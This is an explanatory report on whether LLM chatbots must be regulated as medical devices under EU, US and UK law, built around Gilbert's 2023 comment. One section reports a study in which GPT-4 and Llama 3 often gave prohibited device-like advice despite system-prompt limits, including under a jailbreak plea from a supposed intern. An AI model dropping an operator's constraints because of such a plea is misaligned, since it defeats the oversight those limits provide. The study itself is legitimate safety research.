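# Stephen Gilbert's case that large language model chatbots need approval as medical devices

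## How device law treated chatbots before June 2023

In June 2023 Stephen Gilbert, of the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health in Dresden, and four co-authors published the comment "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices" in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt, need this approval when people use them for medical decisions.

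Whether Gilbert's case is right depends on how the law defines a medical device. Broadly, a device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software can qualify, just as a scanner or a pacemaker can. Makers of riskier devices must pass premarket review, an assessment of safety and performance before sale, and must keep collecting evidence once the product is in use (postmarket monitoring). These rules don't apply to a product that is not a device, even if many people consult it about their health. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general-purpose chatbot and claimed no medical use for it. Whether it was a device therefore depends largely on its maker's purpose, which American law calls the intended use, and on what regulators may treat as evidence of that purpose.

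### European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, governs medical devices, which it defines as instruments, appliances, software or other articles that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose in human beings. The main purposes are diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The list also covers injuries and disabilities, investigating or replacing part of the anatomy or a bodily process, and providing information from specimens such as blood. The definition excludes products that work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means.

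EU law defines a product's "intended purpose" by what its maker says in the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials or statements, and the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's assessment of the clinical data on its product. The definition does not include how people actually use the product. Because it does include advertising, a company that promotes its software as a symptom checker can give it a medical purpose even if the instructions never mention one. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of the regulation) adds that software for general purposes is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. On that reading, a general-purpose chatbot does not become a device when a doctor uses it on the ward.

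The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of national authorities, turned these definitions into a sequence of steps for software makers. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) was in force when Gilbert's comment appeared, but it does not bind courts. The early steps exclude software that only stores, transmits or losslessly compresses data, or runs a simple search. They also exclude software that serves no individual patient, such as a medical atlas or a generic treatment pathway. Other software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, including software for patients, such as an app that recommends insulin doses.

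An LLM that composes a reply to one person's account of their symptoms does more than search a library, and it does so for that person, so it would probably pass the early steps. A general-purpose chatbot fails the last one because its maker has stated no medical purpose. The danger of a wrong answer does not change this, because the Medical Device Coordination Group stated that risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device.

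The maker then considers risk to determine the device's class. Rule 11 of the regulation covers software. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but the Coordination Group considered the part about decisions applicable to medical device software in general, which leaves little software in class I.

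Hugh Harvey, one of Gilbert's co-authors, and Mike Pogose applied the rule to an imaginary LLM product in Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device*, a 2023 article for their consultancy, which sells regulatory advice. They started from this grid, based on the Coordination Group's guidance:

| What the software does | Critical risk for the patient | Serious risk | Non-serious risk |
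| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Their product would give a doctor the three most likely diagnoses after an outpatient consultation, and they put it in class IIa. To describe it, they had to limit it to adults and exclude life-threatening conditions, obstetrics and psychiatry. These limits matter because when several rules fit a device, the strictest one applies. If a maker offered an LLM product for advice on any condition, including chest pain, the product could well end up in class III.

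The maker classifies its own device by comparing the intended purpose with 22 classification rules. From class IIa upwards, it also needs a notified body, according to *Classification of medical devices* by the Norwegian regulator, DMP. A notified body is an organisation that a European state designates to audit devices and their makers, and many are private companies. If the audit succeeds, the notified body issues a certificate and the maker puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it conforms to the regulation. No ministry or European agency approves the device, so the word "approval" in the comment's title is loose when applied to the EU, where the practical demand is for certification.

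The regulation applies to devices that companies offer online to people in the EU, even when the company runs the product from another continent. Supplying a device for free in the course of business also counts as putting it on the market.

### United States

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices, in section 201(h), as articles intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The definition excludes products that achieve their main purpose through chemical action or by being metabolised, as well as certain software functions.

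American law admits a wider range of evidence about a product's intended use than European law does. The federal rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Labels, advertisements and spoken statements can show that intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, for example where the firm knows that customers use the product for something it neither labels nor advertises it for. However, if a device is already authorised, or is exempt from notifying the FDA before sale, it does not acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that healthcare providers use it in a new way. This exception does not cover a general-purpose chatbot with no regulatory status as a device, so its maker's knowledge of medical use is at least admissible as evidence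 of intent.

Some commenters wanted the FDA to count only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The agency refused and explained why in the Federal Register (2021). It cited a case in which a seller marketed cocaine substitutes as incense marked "not for drug use"; the appeals court held that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". Another case concerned balloons of laughing gas sold in the parking lot of a rock concert. These cases are poor matches for a chatbot company because the sellers hid the one real use they had in mind, whereas people use a chatbot for many ordinary things. A case about latex surgeons' gloves is somewhat closer, since the court looked at who the customers were and what they did with the product.

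The FDA's view was also open to dispute. The National Law Review, writing about an earlier version of the rule, observed that courts had nearly always judged intended use by the maker's promotional claims, and that the exceptions involved unusual facts. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the issue in a 2000 tobacco case, although four dissenting justices sided with the FDA. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" therefore protected a maker less in the US than in the EU, but it was unclear how much less.

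Once a product is a device, it goes into one of three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and need only general controls, such as registration and proper labelling. Class II devices also face special controls, which can include performance standards or particular tests, and class III is for the highest risks. There are three main routes to market:

- **510(k):** the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most class II devices that need review take this route, and the FDA "clears" them.
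- **De Novo:** the maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, for which no equivalent exists, asks the FDA to place it in class I or II. Later products can then use it as their point of comparison.
- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a class III device submits scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

Only the last of these is an approval in the strict American sense. Hardian Health thought an LLM product might need the De Novo route because the technology was new, which would take longer and involve closer scrutiny than a 510(k).

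### The decision-support exemption

Much software that advises doctors never has to take any of these routes. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA published its interpretation in September 2022, in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The software must meet all four criteria:

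1. **It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of such signals.** The FDA took "image" broadly. A photograph that someone took for another reason becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.
2. **It displays, analyses or prints medical information.** For the FDA this meant the kind of information that clinicians normally exchange about a patient, together with sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies that someone has independently verified.
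3. **It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.** A list of options passes, even a ranked one. A single specific diagnosis or treatment plan fails, as does a risk score for a particular disease, and so does anything meant for time-critical decisions.
4. **It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations,** so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommended a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation.

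The third and fourth criteria reflect a concern about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. At the FDA's webinar on *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Jessica Paulsen, an FDA division director, explained that users who receive a single answer are more likely to accept it without weighing other information, and that urgency makes this worse. The law firm Akin Gump's client note, *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), concluded that the final text made the exemption significantly narrower than it was in the FDA's 2019 draft. The 2022 guidance was in force when Gilbert and his colleagues wrote, but the FDA has since replaced it with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

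An LLM fits these criteria badly. The same model may answer a doctor's question about a patient with a cough with a list of possibilities, which meets the third criterion, and then with a single diagnosis, which does not. The fourth criterion looks even harder to meet, because a doctor cannot review the basis for a recommendation if it has not been disclosed, and in 2023, as Hardian Health pointed out, the developers of ChatGPT had not made public how they built and trained the model.

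Software that advises patients or caregivers falls outside the exemption because the third criterion requires the user to be a professional. Such software is a device if its maker intends it to support decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA may still exercise enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce device rules against a class of low-risk products. Paulsen's example was software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments. The policy she cited, the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), is one of several piecemeal policies. The FDA drafted a general software policy in 1989, withdrew it in 2005 and never issued an overarching replacement.

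### United Kingdom

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was the one regulator that addressed LLMs by name. Its short blog post of 3 March 2023, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, mentioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard. According to the post, an LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if it serves only general purposes and its developer makes no claim of medical use. An LLM that a company develops, adapts or directs towards specifically medical purposes is likely to be one. A developer's claim that its LLM can serve a medical purpose probably has the same effect.

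The MHRA also warned companies that build medical products on somebody else's model. Many open-source LLMs would count as "software of unknown provenance", meaning that the device maker cannot document how they were developed. Makers normally show that they developed their software properly by following a recognised standard, which may be difficult without the model's records. The regulator did not exempt LLM-based devices, even though their makers might struggle to comply.

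### What was unsettled in June 2023

The hardest case was a general-purpose chatbot whose maker knew, as everyone did, that people were consulting it about their health. Under the British statement and the EU definition of intended purpose, such a chatbot would probably not be regulated as a device. The American rule left more room to regulate it, but the FDA's guidance on decision support dated from two months before ChatGPT's release and did not cover LLMs. The European Commission could also have settled the question for the EU, because the Medical Device Regulation lets it decide, after consulting the Coordination Group, whether a whole category of products counts as devices.

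For LLM health applications, meaning products built on an LLM and offered for a health-related use, the doubt was more about whether anyone could comply. Harvey and Pogose thought compliance "most likely impossible" for the time being. A clinical investigation would have to cover an enormous range of possible cases, ideally with the system unchanged throughout, but the company supplying the underlying model could change or withdraw it without warning. Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK were still working on plans that would let makers update such software within limits agreed in advance. More than a year after the comment, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) reported in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* that the FDA had not yet authorised any LLM for clinical decision support.

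## What the June 2023 comment argued

Five people from device regulation, law and digital health wrote the comment. This account relies on their public summaries and later papers. Gilbert is a professor of medical device regulatory science who worked in industry for five years before returning to academia in 2022, according to Yale Podcasts' *Large Language Model-based Chatbots and Medical Regulation*. Hugh Harvey is managing director of Hardian Health, according to Chartable's *LLMs as medical devices with Dr Hugh Harvey*. Tom Melvin taught device regulation at Trinity College Dublin after serving as a senior medical officer at Ireland's device regulator, according to the University of Galway's *Expert in medical device regulation joins Institute for Clinical Trials*. Erik Vollebregt works at Axon Lawyers in Amsterdam, and Paul Wicks is a neuropsychologist who advises digital health companies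 on evidence.

Some of the comment's authors had a commercial interest in the subject. In a later paper on it, *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025), Gilbert declared share options in Ada Health and past or present consulting for the company. Ada makes a symptom checker, Ada Assess, which Hardian Health cites as an existing class IIa device with a CE mark. Wicks has advised Ada and the mental health chatbot company Woebot, according to BMJ Future Health's *Paul Wicks*. Ada would gain if rival chatbots had to meet the same rules as its own product, and Harvey's firm would gain if companies needed help meeting them. These interests matter more for the authors' judgements about how dangerous chatbots are than for their legal argument, which anyone can check against the law.

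### From medical use to approval

The argument has four steps:

1. Software with a medical purpose is a medical device in both the EU and the US.
2. A chatbot that people use for medical decisions has a medical purpose.
3. The American decision-support exemption doesn't help, because the chatbot cannot explain its answers.
4. The chatbot therefore needs approval as a device.

The authors' abstract for a talk, the Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), states the second step most directly, saying that LLMs become medical devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making". TU Dresden's press release, *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), makes a nearly as strong claim, that almost every medical use of an LLM requires regulatory control in the EU and the US.

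The third step matters only for software aimed at clinicians, because the exemption never covered advice to patients. Gilbert later softened his position even on software for clinicians. In 2025 he, Freyer and colleagues accepted that some LLM applications for professionals might not count as devices in the US. There is at least a case for exempting an application that shows a doctor the guideline passages behind its answer, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 showed no sources.

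Gilbert and his co-authors considered the issue urgent because most people look up their symptoms online before they see a doctor, and in mid-2023 search engines were about to build in chatbots. A TU Dresden press release warned that people might trust an answer more when it came as part of a conversation. It also said that chatbots had already given harmful medical responses, and that people had already run "experiments" with them on patients who had not consented.

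### Use and intended use

The second step goes further than the law did. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash is using it medically, but that does not give OpenAI a medical purpose. Five months earlier, four of the five authors had noted in *Can Apple and Google continue as health app gatekeepers* (Sadare, Melvin and colleagues, 2023) that device rules exclude general-purpose software in healthcare settings, such as word processors and spreadsheets. Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot can suggest a cause for someone's chest pain. That difference is a reason to change the definition of a device, or to interpret it differently, but it doesn't show that the existing definition covers the chatbot.

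If a company sells an LLM as a symptom checker, the authors are right that it needs approval as a medical device, and few lawyers would disagree. If patients use an LLM for medical decisions on their own initiative, the claim conflicts with the EU definition of intended purpose and with the MHRA's position, and in the US the question was unsettled. The comment's title suggests that the claim covers both cases, because it refers to LLM chatbots in general without mentioning what their makers promise.

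Gilbert's later work is more careful about this, though not consistently. Freyer and colleagues tied device status to the manufacturer's intention and concluded that "some" LLM health applications qualify. A year earlier, Gilbert had taken a broader view with Freyer, Wiest and Jakob Kather, an oncologist in Dresden. According to the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of large language models in medicine*, a summary of their 2024 paper, an application is a device in both the EU and the US if it offers laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. A general-purpose chatbot would meet that test if, for example, it told someone what their rash probably was.

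The argument is strongest for apps whose makers plainly claim a medical use. Freyer and colleagues examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. It contained a chatbot called AI Doctor, which ran on GPT-4 and let users choose among five characters, each presented as an expert in a different medical field. When a reviewer described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and did not mention a blood clot in the lung. The app opened with a disclaimer that it did not replace professional advice, but they considered it a medical device because it claimed a medical purpose. They listed 16 LLM health applications on or close to the market in late 2024, and none had approval as a device in the EU or the US. A few, such as a tool for writing clinical notes, may not have needed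 it. They also found no evidence that regulators in either place had enforced the rules against unapproved LLM products.

For general-purpose chatbots, the better argument is that regulation should depend on what a product does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, a December 2025 comment from Gilbert's group, takes this approach to mental health and proposes regulating LLMs that provide therapy-like functions as devices. Some people who work with the British rules have come to a similar view. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at a February 2026 workshop felt that a product's actual functions and risks should decide its status, and that a maker's stated intent or a simple disclaimer was not enough. The MHRA published these views without adopting them as policy.

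A test based on function is also hard to apply. The delegates thought that software that tells a user "You have this disease" is likely to be a medical device, but they saw less of a problem with "You may have this disease". An LLM can produce either sentence in reply to the same question. The delegates also regarded advice to walk 10,000 steps a day as a lifestyle tip for most people, but possibly as medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

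Two later reviews suggest that the gap persisted. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 systematic review, describes LLMs as still entering medical use through it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, points out that general-purpose LLMs carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly does so.

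### Why the answers were hard to verify

The case for regulation also rests on a technical claim. An LLM learns to predict likely text, and TU Dresden stressed that it has no model of medical "ground truth" to check a sentence against. Gilbert said in the 2023 press release that nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of a chatbot's clinical information, or of the evidence behind it.

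Gilbert, Kather and Hogan (2024) defined three of the problems that follow from this in *Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators*. Hallucination is the invention of plausible facts, such as a drug interaction that doesn't exist. Opaqueness is the lack of an explanation or source for an answer, so a doctor cannot trace the evidence. Non-determinism means that answers vary with the time, language or phrasing of a question, so one correct answer does not guarantee another. They added that LLMs do well on topics that come up often in their training data and worse in deep technical fields. A test made up of common complaints would therefore overstate their performance.

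The range of possible questions makes these problems worse. Software that reads mammograms receives one kind of input and looks for one disease, whereas people can type anything into a chatbot, including several symptoms at once, a wrong medication name or a question about somebody else. If the chatbot's developer uses another firm's LLM, that firm may also change the model after the tests.

This report's own calculation, not the authors', gives an idea of how much testing this could require. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its chatbot gives harmful answers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in *n* independent cases would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases. The company would therefore need about 3,000 cases with no harmful answers, or about 4,700 with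 at most one.

The cases would have to resemble what real users ask, and qualified people would have to judge every answer. The result would apply to one use and one version of the model. The same assurance for each of ten uses would take about 30,000 cases, and a new version could mean starting again. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 would take only about 300 cases, and that threshold might be reasonable for a low-risk product. For a popular chatbot, even 1 in 1,000 may be too many, since it would mean 1,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. Delegates at the MHRA workshop made the same general point, that a low error rate before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used.

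### What the authors asked of developers

The authors did not want to keep LLMs out of medicine. Through the Digital Medicine Society they called the problem "an addressable challenge" and made four requests of developers:

- state a specific intended purpose;
- match the development work to the product's risk class;
- constrain what users can ask and what the model can answer;
- manage quality throughout, which in device regulation means a documented system for controlling design, testing, changes and complaints.

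The first and third requests make testing feasible. A product that only explains how to use an asthma inhaler has far fewer possible cases to test than one that discusses any illness, provided that it refuses other questions. Freyer and colleagues similarly argued that benchmarks are easier to develop for a narrow task because the relevant performance measures are easier to identify. However, an instruction alone is not enough to constrain a model. In the 2024 test by Weissman and colleagues, LLMs readily gave device-like advice even when instructed to stay within the FDA's guidance.

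Freyer and colleagues attributed further recommendations to the comment. Developers should not build health applications on models that their makers neither intend nor authorise for healthcare, which at the time ruled out most available LLMs. Researchers should develop specific benchmarks and testing pathways, possibly including clinical trials. A health professional should make the final decision, with LLMs informing it.

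That last recommendation suits a hospital much better than a consumer app. Someone who consults a chatbot at home has no professional to check the answer and may struggle to notice a mistake. The workshop delegates doubted that lay users would recognise when a product was operating outside its validated purpose, and suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors".

The request for constraints also has a drawback that the authors' summaries don't address. If a regulated product refuses most questions, people may go back to a general-purpose chatbot that answers them but has had less medical testing, unless it is restricted too. Delegates at the MHRA workshop saw this conflict and recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice.

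### The MedGPT example

Harvey and Pogose use an imaginary diagnostic assistant, MedGPT, to show what the four requests would involve in practice. MedGPT would combine the doctor's prompts with a curated medical database, the patient's record and a transcript of the consultation. In their draft intended use statement, they limit the patients and conditions it covers and specify that its list of three diagnoses only assists the doctor, who must not rely on it for a formal diagnosis.

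Their likely placement in class IIa depends heavily on that condition, because software that diagnoses a serious illness would be in class IIb. A notified body might reasonably ask how much a list of three diagnoses differs from a diagnosis. Excluding immediately life-threatening conditions doesn't settle this, since an outpatient with vague symptoms may have cancer.

Harvey and Pogose proposed combining the LLM with a retrieval program, which fetches material from the curated database, and a rules-based module, which controls the exchange. The system compares the LLM's draft with the database and sends it back for correction if the two disagree. Simple if-then rules block questions about excluded subjects such as obstetrics and keep answers in a fixed format. Harvey and Pogose thought most of these parts would be relatively easy to validate, but they identified three major hurdles.

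To build a curated database, someone would have to select and check the material, because medical papers can be biased or out of date, and guidelines and disease rates differ between countries. They would also have to pay for access to much of the material and deal with the part that machines cannot read.

Another problem is that the LLM itself would be software of unknown provenance. Without the supplier's records, the maker of MedGPT could not validate the LLM under IEC 62304, a standard for developing medical software, and so could not claim to have dealt with all the risks. Hardian Health predicted that no system with an LLM at its core would win approval until someone produced a model with the required documentation. It named Google's Med-PaLM, a medical LLM, as a possible candidate.

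Harvey and Pogose expected clinical validation to be the largest hurdle. They suggested showing that MedGPT's lists were no worse than clinicians' lists, in a study large enough to examine many patient subgroups. An independent panel might have to approve the test cases, and experts would have to agree on which answers were acceptable. If the company also wanted to claim that MedGPT saved doctors time, it would need another study comparing clinics that used MedGPT with clinics that didn't.

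After certification, the company would have to monitor potentially billions of questions and answers, and repeat its clinical investigation in each country where it wanted to sell. Hardian Health estimated that the whole process would take millions in capital and several years, and warned that the technology might be out of date by the end. Harvey and Pogose also questioned whether the product made commercial sense, because a doctor usually has a good idea of the likely diagnoses already. Hardian sells help with this process, but their doubts about the business case did little to serve its interests.

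### What has changed since 2023

In June 2023 TU Dresden stated that no LLM at the time offered explainability, low bias, predictability, correctness and verifiable outputs. By 2024 the EKFZ for Digital Health reported that newer models performed better in medical applications, and developers have since made progress on several of these problems.

The most studied remedy for invented facts is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up trusted documents and the LLM bases its answer on them. It featured in 18 of the studies in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 systematic review. Gilbert and colleagues preferred a version that uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. For example, an entry might link "COVID-19" to "fever" with the label "has symptom". They judged that an LLM alone was suitable only for low-risk medical information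 tasks, but that an LLM combined with a knowledge graph might be approvable for moderate-risk ones. Gilbert also told TU Dresden (2024) that such combinations were more likely to win early approval from conservative regulators. In the paper, he and his colleagues still warned of important inaccuracies, and an LLM can misinterpret a correct source or overlook relevant information.

Researchers have also begun to measure errors more systematically. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scheme for classifying the mistakes LLMs make when summarising medical text. For a narrow task like this, a developer can compare each summary with the original and count the statements that have no basis in it.

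The problem of changing models has eased somewhat in the US, where the FDA has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans. Regulators were still working on these advance agreements about updates in 2023. The guidance helps a company that controls its own model more than one whose supplier changes the model without notice.

By February 2026, TORTUS, an LLM product that turns consultations into clinical notes and letters, was a class I device in the UK. Its maker had declared that class itself, a much easier route than the one Harvey and Pogose described for MedGPT. According to the MHRA workshop report, TORTUS would probably need to be reclassified if it began supporting diagnosis or other clinical decisions. Workshop delegates worried that companies could present class I self-certification as a mark of quality.

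## Replies and tests of the argument, 2023 to 2026

Most researchers who took up the question after June 2023 did not respond to Gilbert. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) analysed EU law in the same month without citing his comment, and Weissman and colleagues did not cite it when they tested two LLMs against the FDA's criteria. Gilbert's own group came closest to a direct exchange in January 2025, when Freyer and colleagues discussed the comment alongside rival proposals and responded to some of them.

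### Objections to the device route

Freyer and colleagues described a debate between two camps, one of which puts progress first. That camp holds that device rules don't suit software that changes quickly, and that they slow development, raise costs and favour firms in less regulated countries. Only one of the four works Freyer and colleagues cited for this view concerns device regulation. Of the others, two are news reports of businesses objecting to the EU's AI Act and one is a commentary on AI regulation in general. Hardian Health's estimate of several years and millions in capital is more relevant, although a high cost counts against the rules only if cheaper ones would protect patients about as well.

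*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* makes a more technical version of the objection. Device law expects a maker to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of its product. The paper argues that an LLM's general capabilities conflict with this approach, even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task. Open-ended questions make an LLM hard to test, and they also make its risks hard to list.

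The cautious camp holds that LLM health applications are too unpredictable for any role in medical decisions for now, and that no route to approval exists. Freyer and colleagues cited Gilbert's 2023 comment in support of the second claim. If they read it correctly, its demand for approval amounted to at least a temporary ban. Gilbert tries to avoid that result in much of his later work.

Freyer and colleagues cited Stefan Harrer's 2023 article on the ethics of medical LLMs both for the technology's unpredictable risks and as support for a compromise. According to their summary, Harrer wanted LLMs to inform human decisions without replacing them, under a framework covering liability, transparency, biased training data and privacy. His answer about who should decide was much the same as Gilbert's.

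Blumenthal and Patel (2024) proposed a bigger change. They would stop treating clinical LLMs as devices and regard them as a form of intelligence, to be trained and tested much as clinicians are. This might cope with the breadth of LLMs' uses, since medical schools don't examine students on every patient they will meet. Freyer and colleagues replied that the idea was still highly speculative and did not fit existing law. They also thought it blurred the difference between an LLM and a product built on one, since the product shares many features with software that regulators already authorise as devices.

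### Gaps between device law and the AI Act

Hauglid and Mahler read the EU definition of a medical device literally and wrote that ChatGPT does not meet it because it serves a general purpose. This contradicts the broad reading of Gilbert's title. They were more worried about products that have an obvious medical role but receive little scrutiny.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was then a proposal. Its main requirements, such as human oversight and controls on training data, would apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device would count as high-risk only if a notified body had to assess it. A maker that could put its product in class I would therefore avoid both that outside assessment and most of the AI Act.

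Hauglid and Mahler thought that a therapy chatbot could fall into class I because no other classification rule applied to it. Rule 11, the rule for software, mentions software that informs decisions or monitors the body, but a therapy chatbot delivers the treatment itself. Rule 22 puts some therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function in class III. It covers only devices that act on "biological functions", which talking therapy does not obviously do.

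That conclusion is open to challenge. The Medical Device Coordination Group's 2019 guidance included an example of class III software that adapts treatment for depression to its own diagnostic feedback. Hauglid and Mahler answered that the example did not fit the wording of Rule 22 and that the Group had left it out of its 2021 guidance. The Group's broad reading of Rule 11 would also put the chatbot in at least class IIa. The same chatbot might therefore belong in the lowest class or the highest, and its maker initially decides which class applies.

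Hauglid and Mahler's other example was software that listens to a consultation and writes the patient's record. The EU's Court of Justice indicated in 2017 that software that only collects, archives and transmits data is not a device. A tool that transcribes speech might therefore not count as a device, while one that summarises it probably would. Yet a wrong dose in the record is dangerous in either case, and Hauglid and Mahler expected some makers to play down how much their products generate.

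Hauglid and Mahler suggested adding AI medical devices to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, or writing a new device rule for generative products that provide treatment on their own. They doubted that listing all health-related AI was justified, because it would include many low-risk products. Neither suggestion would apply to ChatGPT. Negotiators were also considering duties for general-purpose systems, but Hauglid and Mahler expected that a provider could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. By January 2025 the AI Act was law, but Freyer and colleagues still found its implications for LLM health applications unclear.

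### Can instructions keep an LLM outside device law?

In the US, a company might try to stay within the decision-support exemption by putting instructions in its model's prompt. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this with the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Their prompt described the model as a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, used in a doctor's office. It said the model could support a professional's judgement but not replace it, and must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

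Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties. The first asked for advice on preventive care, and the second described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model break its rules, in which the user pleaded to be only an intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran everything five times, which gives 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They counted the responses that the FDA's criteria would treat as the output of a device:

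| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's first result slightly overstates its performance, because in four of the 25 preventive-care responses the model began to give device-like advice, then replaced the text with a refusal.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in March 2025. Weissman discussed it in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a post from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the models gave device-like advice even when the researchers showed them one or more examples of acceptable answers.

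The percentages measure the legal status of the advice, not whether it was harmful. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose counts as device-like advice, but it is correct, so a model that obeyed the prompt perfectly might have been less useful. Weissman and colleagues judged all the recommendations clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because their table lists "give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

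The experiment supports Gilbert's view that a medical LLM needs firm constraints, and shows that a written instruction did not firmly constrain the models tested. It did not test stronger measures, such as the if-then filters in Hardian Health's design, so it doesn't show that LLMs can't be constrained. The FDA has since replaced the guidance behind the prompt, and both companies have replaced the models, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

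Weissman and colleagues presented their study as adding to earlier calls for new regulatory approaches, including a 2023 article by Meskó and Topol on the need for oversight of LLMs. Gilbert had asked developers to state a specific purpose and stick to it, but Weissman and colleagues raised the possibility of authorising an LLM for "generalized" decision support, without tying it to particular conditions. They also suggested that regulators could authorise the company, which would avoid a separate evaluation of each product. Weissman told Penn LDI that a general authorisation would probably be easier than holding an LLM to a single use, but he didn't think anyone yet knew how to ensure safety across such a broad scope.

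### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Weissman's team wrote all the messages in its study. In February 2026 Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study in which ordinary people wrote them. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

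The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the course of action, and about 43% of all responses were correct.

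Much of the loss happened in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of chats, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in just seven of those. People then failed to pick out the right suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

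Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between each model's score on medical exam questions and its users' results on matching scenarios, which may be the most important result for device regulation. Simulated patients, played by another LLM, did better than real people and predicted their results only weakly. This is a problem for Blumenthal and Patel's idea of testing an LLM like a clinician, if that means giving it exams. It is also a warning for Gilbert, who had asked for specific benchmarks and only suggested that clinical trials might be necessary. A product could pass a benchmark that leaves out the user and still fail at home.

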